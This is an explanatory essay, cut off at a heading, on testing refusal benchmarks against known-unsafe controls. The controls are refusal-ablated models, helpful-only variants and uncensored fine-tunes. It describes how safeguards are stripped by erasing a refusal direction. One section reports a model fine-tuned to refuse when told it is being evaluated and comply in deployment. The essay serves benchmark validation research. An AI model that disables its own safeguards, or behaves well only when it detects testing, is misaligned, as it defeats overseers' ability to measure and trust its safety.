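# Testing safety benchmarks on models known to be unsafe

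## What a positive control is and which models serve as one

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside researchers use to estimate how often an AI model behaves harmfully. One common kind measures whether a chat model refuses to help with harmful acts such as building a weapon or defrauding someone. Developers have to train models to refuse such requests. A *safety-trained model* has had this training and is in the form its developer released.

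A *positive control* is a test case known to have the property a test is meant to detect, so it shows whether the test can detect it. For a safety benchmark, the positive control is a model that researchers already know to be unsafe. Suppose a safety-trained model scores 95% on a refusal benchmark. The model may really decline nearly every harmful request, or almost any model might score 95%, because the prompts rarely draw harmful answers or because the grader misses them. Running the benchmark on the known-unsafe model can separate these explanations. If that model also scores 95%, the first score was no evidence of safety.

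### How a refusal benchmark works

The researcher sends the model a list of harmful prompts and collects the responses. A *judge*, usually a second language model or a smaller classifier, labels each response, and the score is the share of responses with a given label. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measures the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful prompts the model refused. It also reports an over-refusal rate, the same share for benign prompts, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) uses a judge model to decide whether each response is unsafe and reports the share that is. The two measures can disagree when, for example, a model gives a rambling, useless answer to a question about explosives, which is not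 a refusal but is not very dangerous either.

Some tests use a conversation in place of a single prompt. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) presents SimpleAudit, a tool for settings with no labelled benchmark. One model, the *auditor*, plays the user and probes the tested model over several turns. The judge then grades the transcript from 0, the most severe failure, to 4. The tool averages the grades and rescales the result to 0–100. It also reports the share of zeros, because a high average can hide a few very bad conversations.

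An error at any step can hide unsafe behaviour, and the judge is an obvious weak point. Gautam and colleagues compared judges of different sizes with a frontier model. Of the cases that the frontier model rated critical or high, the smallest judge, with 4 billion parameters, labelled 44% as minor or harmless. The two larger local judges that they considered usable missed about 10%. Judges may also be tested on very few examples. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) validated its judge on ten human-labelled prompts. That is enough to expose a badly broken judge, but a judge that errs on one response in ten would still agree with all ten human labels about a third of the time.

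The scoring rule can fail even when every label is right. R-Judge is a benchmark in which the tested model reads 571 records of AI agents at work and says whether each one is safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) worked out what a program would score if it answered "unsafe" every time. The benchmark uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe records caught). If a fraction π of the records is unsafe, the constant answer has recall 1 and precision π, so

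F1 = 2π / (1 + π).

With π = 0.527, that comes to 0.690. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly cleared 97% of the safe records, scored 0.702. A reader who saw only o3-mini's score would not know that a program giving every record the same answer comes within 0.012 of it. The constant answer is about the easiest control to run, and it shows that F1 alone does not measure what people want from this benchmark.

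### From the laboratory to the benchmark

Laboratories face the same ambiguity whenever a test comes back negative. If a forensic analyst finds no DNA on a swab, the swab may be clean or a reagent may have failed. So the analyst runs a sample known to contain DNA through the same procedure. If that sample also tests negative, the analyst can't conclude that the swab is clean. *Positive Control*, a forensic lexicon entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the control as a known sample, run with the test's own reagents, that should give a positive response.

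FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance that US, European and Japanese regulators share, defines *assay sensitivity* as a clinical trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a new drug does no better than placebo, either the drug is ineffective or the trial could not have shown an effect. To tell which, the guidance recommends adding a third group of patients, who receive a drug that is known to work. If the known drug beats placebo and the new one does not, the new drug is ineffective. If neither beats placebo, the trial can't show whether the new drug works.

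A safety benchmark is closer to a trial meant to show that a drug does *not* cause some side effect. The FDA says such a trial should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect, because otherwise nobody knows whether the trial would have detected it. The FDA's guidance also points out that researchers have less incentive to run a careful trial when they hope to find no difference than when they hope to find one, because sloppy work tends to obscure differences. A developer hoping for a clean safety score has the same weak incentive, since mild prompts and a lenient judge both improve the score.

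A positive control with a very large effect can be a poor one, as heart-safety studies of drugs show. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, a segment of the heartbeat on an electrocardiogram, and this can lead to dangerous rhythms. Regulators worry about a lengthening of around 5 milliseconds. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), a study that finds no such effect counts only if a drug known to lengthen the interval did so in the same study. The lower end of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for that drug's effect has to be above zero, and the study has to be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A study that detects a lengthening of 20 milliseconds may still miss one of 5. Similarly, a benchmark that catches a model that complies with every harmful request could still overlook a model that complies with one in twenty.

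AI researchers have begun to borrow the idea of a positive control. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) audited activation steering, a technique that changes a model's behaviour by adding to its internal activations, and their main result was negative. They then ran the full test on an easier case, steering models to continue English text in French, and it passed in two model families. In their view, a negative audit cannot be interpreted until someone has shown that the test can be passed.

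Gautam and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety scores. They ask whether their tool separates safety-trained models from versions of the same models with refusal removed. They say a positive result would show that the scores respond to the tested model's behaviour, but would not yet show anything about safety in real use. Researchers must already have shown by other means that the control model is unsafe (a *manipulation check*), so its score is evidence only about the benchmark.

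### Three kinds of unsafe reference model

A *helpful-only model* is a variant that its developer trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes snapshots "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed", several of which the company tested alongside snapshots with full safety training. Developers mostly build these models to find out what a model could do if it did not refuse. For example, in the September 2026 results for its Mythos 5.1 model, Anthropic used the helpful-only variant to measure capability in an evaluation of AI-run influence campaigns. The same variant would serve equally well as a control for a refusal benchmark. It is the natural choice for a closed commercial model because it comes from the same developer and the same base, but outsiders can use it only if the developer lets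 them.

Outsiders have approximated helpful-only models using models whose weights are public. For example, Jinx-32B is a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. But according to *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, existing helpful-only models still do not fully comply with StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful requests.

A *refusal-ablated* model, often called "abliterated", is an open-weight model edited to disable the internal signal behind refusal. As a language model processes text, its internal state at each step is a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters depended largely on a single direction in that space. Erasing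 the direction stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones as well. The edit had little effect on the models' other abilities. This makes it attractive for a control, because the original and edited models form a *matched pair*, two models meant to differ only in safety. Anyone can download an edited model or make one from open weights, but only the developer can make one from a closed model.

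Later work has found more than one direction that controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions in 2025 that can each control refusal. Joad and colleagues found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Erasing the safety direction mostly ended refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined about 30–50% of requests that were incomplete, impossible for it to carry out or unsuitable for other reasons. These remaining refusals may not matter much for a safety benchmark, because it doesn't count them.

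*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that a model's internal representation of a request as harmful is separate from its tendency to refuse. In one purpose-built task, steering along the harmfulness direction and steering along the refusal direction produced opposite behaviour. A refusal-ablated model may therefore still represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. The edit makes the model unsafe by making it comply, without giving it harmful aims of its own.

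The third kind, the *safeguard-removing fine-tune*, is a safety-trained model that someone has trained further until it complies with requests it used to refuse. Public model repositories hold many of these under names like "uncensored". Anyone with the weights, some computing power and suitable training data can produce one. It is unsafe in the same way as the other two kinds, but it matches the original model less closely because the new training data can change its tone, knowledge and skill as well as whether it refuses.

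All three kinds can be very unsafe. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) reports compliance rates of 0.93 for a refusal-ablated Llama 3.1 8B, 1.00 for a refusal-ablated Gemma 2 9B and 0.97 for DarkIdol, an uncensored fine-tune of Llama. These models are suitable controls for a benchmark that measures refusal, but not for a test of deception or sabotage. For those tests, researchers train a *model organism*, a model deliberately made to show the specific bad behaviour.

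### The four possible results

Running a benchmark on a matched pair gives one of four results. A model is "flagged" if its score marks it as unsafe and "passed" if its score marks it as safe.

| Unsafe version | Safety-trained version | What it suggests at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Passed | The benchmark detects the missing safeguards |
| Passed | Passed | The benchmark cannot see the difference |
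| Flagged | Flagged | The benchmark is too strict, or the safety training does not hold on these prompts |
| Passed | Flagged | The score runs backwards, or measures something else |

A benchmark's makers hope for the result in the top row. Gautam and colleagues use AUROC to measure how reliably scores separate safe runs from unsafe ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen safe run outscores a randomly chosen unsafe one.

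*Detecting Safety Training Modification* contains real examples of the next two rows, although its test is not a refusal benchmark. The test measures how strongly a model's activations separate harmful from harmless content, and passes any model that scores above 3.5. The ablated Gemma passed at 4.54 and DarkIdol at 5.45, although both complied with nearly everything. Gemma's 95% interval ran from 2.53 to 6.61, so it might fail on a different set of prompts, but DarkIdol's score is well above the threshold. Both misses would have gone unnoticed if the validation set had contained only safety-trained models.

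The same instrument flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, in its unmodified form. The label "instruction-tuned" can suggest a safe model, but the flag was correct because the model complied with harmful requests at a rate of 0.95, higher than the ablated Llama. Yoon and colleagues found something similar in Qwen3-32B. In some languages other than English, the original was not much safer than its ablated counterpart because its safeguards often failed to engage. A benchmark that flags both members of a pair may therefore be correct, since a safety-trained model may not be very safe.

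An unsafe model can also outscore a safe one on a benchmark that works as intended. XSTest and OR-Bench consist largely of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so refusing them is a mistake. On the hardest OR-Bench prompts, Yoon and colleagues found that much of the aligned models' loss of usefulness came from wrongly refusing. A refusal-ablated model should do better on such a test, and it will appear safer than the aligned models if someone treats the score as a measure of safety without checking what the test counts.

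## What a benchmark's verdict on an unsafe model can and cannot prove

A score of 95 does not by itself show which attribute a test measures. Psychologists have long had this problem with intelligence tests. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variation in the scores. A thermometer meets both conditions because temperature is real and changes in it move the mercury.

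A benchmark's scores can correlate with safety without measuring it. Suppose larger models refuse more harmful requests and also write more fluently. A judge that rewards fluent writing would then give the safer models higher scores, even if refusing had no effect on the score.

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) consider the tendency to refuse harmful requests a strong candidate for a real attribute because an identifiable training process produces it. However, their analysis with item response theory, which infers hidden traits from patterns of passes and failures, suggests that one popular benchmark measures several tendencies at once. A matched pair, meaning a model and a copy with refusal disabled, addresses the causal condition that the attribute must affect the score. If the copy scores lower, something in the edit caused the drop. Size and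 developer can't explain it because they are the same for both versions.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, Borsboom distinguishes validity, a property of a test, from validation, the work of finding out whether a test has that property. Running a matched pair is validation. He also argues that validity is not a matter of degree, because it depends only on whether a test measures the right attribute, not on how precisely it does so. On this view a very noisy benchmark can be valid and still nearly useless, so a researcher with a matched pair should check both whether the score changes when refusal is removed and how reliably it changes.

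### Why passing the control is not enough

If the edit disabled refusal and the researcher used enough prompts, a benchmark that fails this check does not measure refusal over that range.

A benchmark that correctly rates the unsafe model as less safe proves less than one that fails to. The edit may have changed something besides refusal, such as the model's coherence, and the judge may have reacted to that. The benchmark may also detect refusal but use prompts that are poor tests of safety. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) read 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they found one that would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy to answer, seven that were borderline, and two that were clearly fine. A cautious model will refuse some of these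 prompts and a refusal-ablated model will answer them. The benchmark could therefore separate the two models perfectly while partly measuring their willingness to answer questions like the one about dating apps.

Gautam and colleagues use the term *instrumental validity* for what a control can help to establish. They set three requirements:

- The scores respond to a known difference in safety.
- The tested model accounts for more of the variation in scores than the auditor or the judge does.
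- The scores settle down when the researcher repeats the test.

A matched pair gives direct evidence on the first of these. A tool that meets all three has met them only with one specific combination of scenarios, grading rules, auditor, judge and sampling settings. Gautam and colleagues treat a tool with any of these changed as a new instrument, so a developer who switches to a cheaper judge should run the control again.

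A matched pair cannot show whether the score predicts safety in use, because that would require comparing models' scores with what those models later do with real users. Gautam and colleagues leave this to the organisation that plans to deploy the model.

### Measuring how well the scores separate

AUROC, the measure of separation that Gautam and colleagues use, is easy to work out by hand for a small experiment. Suppose a researcher runs a benchmark four times on each member of a matched pair. The safety-trained model scores 62, 58, 55 and 41, and the unsafe version scores 44, 25, 20 and 18. Compare every safe run with every unsafe run, which makes 16 pairs, and count those in the right order:

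AUROC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / (safe runs × unsafe runs).

Each of the safe scores 62, 58 and 55 is higher than all four unsafe scores, which gives 12 correctly ordered pairs. The safe score of 41 is higher than 25, 20 and 18 but lower than 44, which gives three more. AUROC is therefore 15/16, or 0.94.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not the distance between them. If the unsafe model had scored 54, 40, 39 and 38, AUROC would still be 0.94, although the gap between the two averages would have shrunk from 27 points to 11. AUROC also doesn't depend on the pass mark. With a pass mark of 50, the benchmark in the example flags every unsafe run and one safe run. With a pass mark of 15, it passes every run, so a benchmark with an excellent AUROC can still pass an unsafe model.

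Luck could also produce a good AUROC from so few runs. If the two models scored alike, all 70 ways of labeling four of the eight scores "safe" and the other four "unsafe" would be equally likely. Two of them give an AUROC of 0.94 or higher, so the chance of a result that high by luck is about 3%.

### Reruns are not new models

Gautam and colleagues used ten safe and ten refusal-ablated runs for each model size. There are 184,756 ways to choose which ten of the twenty ranks go to the safe runs, and only one places them above all the ablated runs. If the two versions scored alike, that ranking would occur by chance once in 184,756 experiments on average.

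That is overwhelming evidence, but only that these two models score differently on this benchmark. If someone weighed one Norwegian and one Swede ten times each, and every reading for the Norwegian was higher, they would know which of the two was heavier but almost nothing about Norwegians and Swedes in general.

The strength of the evidence for a general claim about safe and unsafe models depends on the number of independent pairs tested. Suppose removing refusal had no systematic effect on the score, but any two models differed slightly for other reasons. Each pair would then have a 1/2 chance of scoring in the expected order. The chance of every pair doing so would be 1/8 for three pairs, 1/32 for five, and 1/1,024 for ten. Rerunning the benchmark on the same pairs makes each pair's order more certain but doesn't change these probabilities.

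Even the number of pairs can overstate the evidence, because models from one family share training data and methods and so are likely to succeed or fail together. Stewart and colleagues warn about this dependence in their own statistical checks on groups of related models. The three sizes that Gautam and colleagues tested all belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, so as evidence about other models they are equivalent to somewhere between one and three independent pairs.

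Reruns don't add new prompts. Gautam and colleagues used the same eight Norwegian scenarios in every run, and they say that measuring how the choice of scenarios affects results would have taken many more sets of scenarios than they could afford to run. A developer who wants to make a general claim would usually do better to spend a fixed budget on more pairs and prompts than on a twentieth rerun.

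### An extreme control is easy to detect

Almost any working benchmark can distinguish a model that complies with 90% of harmful requests, as many controls do, from one that complies with 5%. But developers and regulators mostly need to compare released models, where the rates might be 5% and 8%. That difference matters because it means 30,000 more harmful answers per million harmful requests.

A standard formula gives the number of prompts that each model has to answer before a test can reliably tell two compliance rates p₁ and p₂ apart:

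n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, so the test detects a real difference four times out of five. For 5% against 8%, the bracket is 0.0475 + 0.0736 = 0.1211 and the squared difference is 0.0009. This gives about 1,055 prompts per model.

| Safer model complies | Less safe model complies | Prompts needed per model |
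|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 5 |
| 5% | 20% | about 70 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 5% | 8% | about 1,055 |
| 5% | 6% | about 8,150 |

The formula is a normal approximation that is inaccurate for very small samples, so the first row comes from an exact calculation (Fisher's test with five prompts per model has 83% power). The other rows treat all responses as independent. Because both models answer the same prompts, a paired test may need somewhat fewer prompts.

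Most benchmarks are too small for the comparisons in the lower rows. HarmBench, a widely used refusal benchmark, has 400 prompts, enough to distinguish 5% from about 10%. A benchmark with 100 prompts can reliably distinguish 5% only from rates of about 17% or higher, though both would easily pass an ordinary positive control.

One remedy is a weaker control, made by replacing a random 3% of the safety-trained model's responses with the ablated model's harmful answers to the same prompts. If the judge and scoring rule don't detect the change, the benchmark can't support claims about differences that small. The test is still incomplete, because a slightly unsafe model may fail in subtler ways than a very unsafe model does on a few prompts. But it takes almost no extra work, since the researcher already has both sets of responses.

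### Spectrum bias in medicine

Doctors ran into the problem of easy cases decades ago. In *Problems of Spectrum and Bias in Evaluating the Efficacy of Diagnostic Tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) argued that a test can seem better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease unless the study includes a broad enough range of sick and healthy patients. They cited the carcinoembryonic antigen blood test for cancer and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection, which had both inspired early optimism and then disappointment. They thought better studies might have prevented both episodes.

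They did not use the term "spectrum bias". *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) attributes the term to later readers and explains why the problem arises. Many diseases lie on a continuum and every measurement has some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people close to the cut-off. A study that leaves those people out overstates the test's accuracy. For example, a pregnancy test would do better among visitors to an antenatal clinic, who would mostly be either obviously pregnant or the friends and relatives of pregnant women, than in the wider community, which would include women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

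Usher-Smith and colleagues also give a hypothetical example. A study compares 40 patients who have bacterial infections, recruited from an ear, nose and throat clinic, with 60 controls from an orthopaedic clinic. The test catches 97% of the infections and correctly clears 97% of the controls. In the general population, the same test catches 72% of infections and correctly clears 92% of people without one. If one in ten of a doctor's patients has an infection, the study's figures imply that a positive result is right 78% of the time, while the general population figures imply that it is right only half the time.

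Testing a benchmark on a matched pair of safe and unsafe models resembles a diagnostic study in which the researcher picks sick and healthy people separately, knowing in advance which is which. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that such studies tend to select people whose true condition is more clear-cut than in practice. A refusal-ablated model is about as clearly unsafe as a model can be. An AUROC of 1.00 on such a pair is therefore probably an upper limit on how well the benchmark would separate safe from unsafe models in a mixed group of released models, many of which are close to whatever threshold a regulator might set.

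Ransohoff and Feinstein described another source of false optimism that also applies to benchmarks. A test can look more accurate than it is when the person interpreting it doesn't work independently of the person establishing the true diagnosis. For a matched pair, the judge therefore shouldn't know which model wrote each response. The same risk is a reason to keep the manipulation check separate from the benchmark.

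### Models that behave well only when tested

A more basic objection is that no finite test of behaviour can show that a model is safe, since an unsafe model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) states this objection as a theorem. It assumes that the tester observes only a finite set of interactions, that models can condition their behaviour on clues that they are being tested, and that there are two possible models that behave identically in every tested interaction but differently elsewhere. The last assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the proof is short. Both models produce exactly the same distribution of test data, so no rule that uses only this data can tell them apart.

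Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulation in which two agents have to cross a 10 × 10 grid without stepping in lava. Visible guardrails always surround the bridge during testing, but only half the time in simulated deployment. The first agent avoids lava whether or not there are guardrails. The second takes the safe path when it finds guardrails and a risky shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 test episodes, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. In deployment, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.4%.

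He also trained the same trick into a small language model, fine-tuning Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to output the label "refuse" when told in its instructions that it was under evaluation and "comply" when told it was in deployment. It followed this rule every time when the instructions used the exact wording from training. The fine-tuning needed only about 1,500 examples, which weakens the hope that ordinary training would make such behaviour unlikely.

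However, the switch usually failed when Santos-Grueiro rephrased the instructions. The model gave the intended label in only 459 of 2,880 cases, and two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label. Only one of the 1,440 rephrased deployment instructions produced "comply". The experiment shows that a model can have this kind of switch, but not that a model could keep one working across the varied prompts of a real benchmark, or that it would produce harmful content and not just a label.

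Positive controls remain useful despite Santos-Grueiro's theorem, which shows that a good score does not prove a model safe everywhere. A positive control shows whether a benchmark flags an unsafe model that behaves the same way in and out of tests, as a refusal-ablated model should. A benchmark that misses such a model has a defect that someone can find and fix, whatever the theorem implies about models that behave differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro himself says that behavioural tests can find violations and remain indispensable.

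His paper also contains a bound that helps the tester. A model can behave differently in tests only to the extent that it has some way to tell tests from ordinary use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is being tested, in natural units (nats), and let V be the largest difference between test and deployment in the probability of any kind of behaviour. With tests and ordinary use equally likely,

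V ≤ √(2I).

If the clues allow a correct guess 55% of the time, I is about 0.005 and V is at most about 0.10. A model that complies with 5% of harmful requests in the test could then comply with at most about 15% in use. If the clues always reveal the test, I is 0.69 and the bound exceeds 1, so it rules nothing out. A test therefore limits how much a model can hide only if it is very realistic. The prompts also count as clues, and a list of 400 blunt requests for weapons and malware doesn't look much like ordinary traffic.

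The objection does show that a refusal-ablated model is the wrong control for hidden behaviour, because a benchmark that flags it may still pass a model with a switch like Santos-Grueiro's. To test for that, a researcher needs to take a model organism with such a switch and check whether the benchmark flags it once the obvious clues are gone. Santos-Grueiro suggests looking at models' internal activations as well as their outputs. That may help, but activation tests need positive controls too, since one of them passed DarkIdol and the ablated Gemma.

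### When two rates are comparable

The *attack success rate* is the share of harmful goals for which a judge decides that an attack got the model to misbehave. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such rates are comparable if it makes sense to compare the quantities they estimate (*conceptual coherence*) and if each rate measures its quantity accurately (*measurement validity*). Many published comparisons fail to meet one of these conditions.

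Comparisons of attack success rates are often misleading because the methods were given different numbers of attempts. In one re-examined study, the researchers gave one attack method 392 attempts per prompt and a rival method only one, then reported success rates of 89% and 31%. If a model answers a harmful prompt 1% of the time, asking 392 times will get at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. The two reported rates measure success over different numbers of attempts, so the gap between them doesn't show which method is better.

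A matched pair avoids this particular problem if the researcher runs both models on the same prompts, with the same number of attempts, the same settings and the same judge. Chouldechova and colleagues set aside attacks that require access to a model's weights, and making a refusal-ablated model requires that access. But once the edited model exists, the benchmark compares two systems, so their analysis of such comparisons fully applies.

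Using the same judge for both models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because a judge can make different mistakes on different models' responses. Let α be the true rate of harmful responses, TPR the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models are equally unsafe, with α = 0.5, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of the first model's harmful responses and 16% of its harmless ones, against 90% and 30% for the second. Real judges' error rates can also differ between models. They cite a report that judges often marked Claude 2.1's unusual way of responding safely as harmful, but rarely made this mistake with other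 models. The choice of judge can matter even more. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that changing the judging method moved one attack's average success rate from 96.0% to 2.7%.

Judge errors matter less for a positive control because the true difference between the models is so large. If two models were equally unsafe, the judge's error rates on them would have to differ by an implausible 85 points on average to produce a measured gap of 85 points. If the judge makes the same errors on both models, the pair can also be used to measure how good the judge is. The formula rearranges to FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α, so the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. Suppose the true rates are 5% and 90% and the benchmark reports 19% and 70%. The true gap is 85 points and the measured gap is 51, so TPR − FPR is 0.6. If a judge flagged harmful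 and harmless responses equally often, TPR − FPR would be zero, and the two models would get the same score however much they differed.

When two released models are ranked at 5% and 8%, a judge that wrongly flags 4% of one model's harmless responses and none of the other's can reverse the order. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each tested model and correcting the rates where it differs. For a matched pair, this means having people label a sample of responses from both versions, because a judge that has graded only polite refusals may do badly on the answers of a model that no longer refuses.

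## Checking that the reference model is unsafe, and otherwise unchanged

A matched pair tests a benchmark only if the model meant to be unsafe is unsafe. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, applied several refusal-removal methods to ten open-weight models and sent each edited model 972 harmful prompts. The edited models' refusal rates ranged from 0.6% to 90%. The highest rate came from a version of Google's Gemma-4-31B, which refused 90.1% of the prompts after the edit and 89.3% before it. If a researcher used that model as the unsafe control, even a perfect refusal benchmark would give both versions about the same score, and the researcher would wrongly blame the benchmark.

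A control must be unsafe in the way the benchmark measures, and it should not differ from its safe counterpart in any other way that affects the score. If the control isn't unsafe in that way, a good benchmark will seem to have missed a problem. A bad benchmark can seem to work if some other difference lowers the control's score.

### Confirming that the model is unsafe

Psychologists who show people a sad film to study the effects of sadness usually also ask them whether they feel sad. This is called a manipulation check, and a reference model needs one too. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) ran a very small one, with six sensitive prompts in Polish and English, before comparing two open-weight models with their refusal-ablated copies. The original models refused all or nearly all of the prompts, and the edited copies refused none or one of the six (0–17%).

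Six prompts are enough to confirm a model's label but too few to estimate its refusal rate. If the prompts are independent, a model that refuses 90% of such requests would refuse at most one of six about once in 18,000 tries, so the edited files were almost certainly labelled correctly. But for a model that refuses none of the six, the 95% interval for its true refusal rate runs from 0 to 46%, and for one refusal in six it runs from 0.4% to 64%. Fafuła treats the result only as a label check.

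The control's compliance rate matters if the researcher wants to use the pair to measure how good the judge is. If the safety-trained model complies with 5% of harmful requests and the control with 90%, the true gap is 85 points, so a measured gap of 51 indicates a poor judge. If the control complies with only 60%, the true gap is 55 points, and the same measurement indicates a very good judge. Six prompts are too few to distinguish these cases. A hundred would be much better, since a model that refuses none of a hundred has a true refusal rate below about 4%.

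The prompts in the check also have to resemble the benchmark's. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports on an edited model that stopped refusing the safe prompts in XSTest altogether. On HarmBench, whose requests are harmful, the attack success rate rose from 14.5% to only 55.5%. A check that used only XSTest would have missed that nearly half of the harmful requests still drew no harmful answer. The subject of the prompts matters too. Many of Young's edited models refused none of his 200 malicious-code prompts but still refused some on other subjects.

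Each edited copy needs its own check, even if someone else has already tested the same editing method. Young repeated the whole edit with a different random seed for ten combinations of model and method. The refusal rate changed by a median of 9.4 points, and in one case by 25.2.

Counting refusals is harder on edited models than on ordinary ones. A simple method is to search the responses for phrases that usually signal a refusal. On eight edited models that other people had published, Young's phrase search counted 22.9% of responses as refusals, while WildGuard, a classifier built for the purpose, counted 6.4%. Edited models often answer the question and attach a disclaimer, which contains the same phrases. Agreement between the two methods, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the 42 edited models in Young's main comparison. Young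 had no human labels to show which method was right, so a researcher who wants to know has to read a sample of the edited model's responses.

### Models that comply but fail at the task

A model can stop refusing without becoming very harmful. When Young's edited models didn't refuse, HarmBench's own classifier labeled about 75% of their answers harmful. Some of the rest may have been unfinished, since about two-thirds of all the answers that weren't refusals hit the length limit.

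If r is the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and c is the chance that an answer it does give is harmful, then

harmful answers = (1 − r) × c.

A benchmark that counts harmful answers doesn't distinguish a high r from a low c. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked coding models of several sizes to add a security flaw to safe code. On one set of programs, an unedited model with 7 billion parameters refused 73% of the requests and succeeded on 22%, while a refusal-ablated model with 3 billion parameters refused 2% and succeeded on 25%. The two are about equally safe by the count of harmful outputs. The smaller model often copied the safe code back with a comment added, or changed the wrong part of it.

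The original small model refused at most 7% of the requests, so this pair would have been a poor control even if both versions had programmed well. Carleo and colleagues' largest model, with 14 billion parameters, provided a much better control pair. The original version refused every request, while the edited version refused none and succeeded on roughly nine in ten.

Incoherence hides unsafe behaviour in the same way, because most judges will label gibberish harmless. The problem was serious in early model organisms of *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of harmful examples misbehaves much more broadly. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues report that earlier organisms were coherent 67% of the time and that their own are coherent 99% of the time. If a judge counts incoherent answers as harmless, an organism that is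 coherent 67% of the time can't score above 67% harmful, even if all its coherent answers are harmful.

Carleo and colleagues guard against this by setting conditions that an edited model has to meet before they use it. It can refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of harmful prompts. Its perplexity on harmless prompts, a measure of how badly it predicts text, has to stay within 0.5 of the original's. Its free-form answers have to be valid and plausible code. If the model fails any of these conditions, they redo the edit. The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but the approach seems right, because a low harm score from a model that hasn't met such conditions is hard to interpret.

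### What else refusal removal changes

Removing refusal does little damage to a model's other abilities by the usual measures. In the criminal-law study, the edited model's scores changed by at most one point on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), HellaSwag (common-sense sentence completion) and IFEval (following explicit instructions about the form of an answer). But its score fell by 7.1 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions to which the popular answer is wrong, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body.

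A refusal-ablated copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, with more than 200,000 downloads, shows much the same pattern. It scores 83.8% on MMLU, against 84.4% for the original. On TruthfulQA's two multiple-choice measures, it scores 34.5% and 51.4%, against 40.3% and 58.3%. These measures use the probabilities the model assigns to fixed answers, so the drop can't come from a change in how often it declines to reply. The uploader describes the edit as crude, which might explain some of the drop but probably not all of it, since Arditi and colleagues also saw TruthfulQA scores fall when they first described the technique.

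A control can therefore look unsafe for reasons that have little to do with refusal. If a developer ran TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark on this pair, the edited model would score lower, and the developer might conclude that the test detects missing safeguards. But the lower score may only mean that the edit made the model more likely to choose popular falsehoods.

Removing refusals more thoroughly can do much more damage to a model's capability. Young's 42 main edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points on the average of five capability tests. When he tried a corrected version of one method on Gemma-4-31B, the share of prompts the model still refused fell from 40% to about 20%, but its average capability score fell by 21.4 points and its score on HumanEval, a programming test, by 53. The measure of disturbance that the editing tool is designed to keep low didn't predict which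 models would lose capability, so a researcher has to test for this directly. Thorough removal doesn't always do this much damage. An edited copy of Qwen3.8-27B that someone else had published refused only 1.4% of Young's prompts, and its average capability score was within a point of the original's.

### Changes in how a model decides

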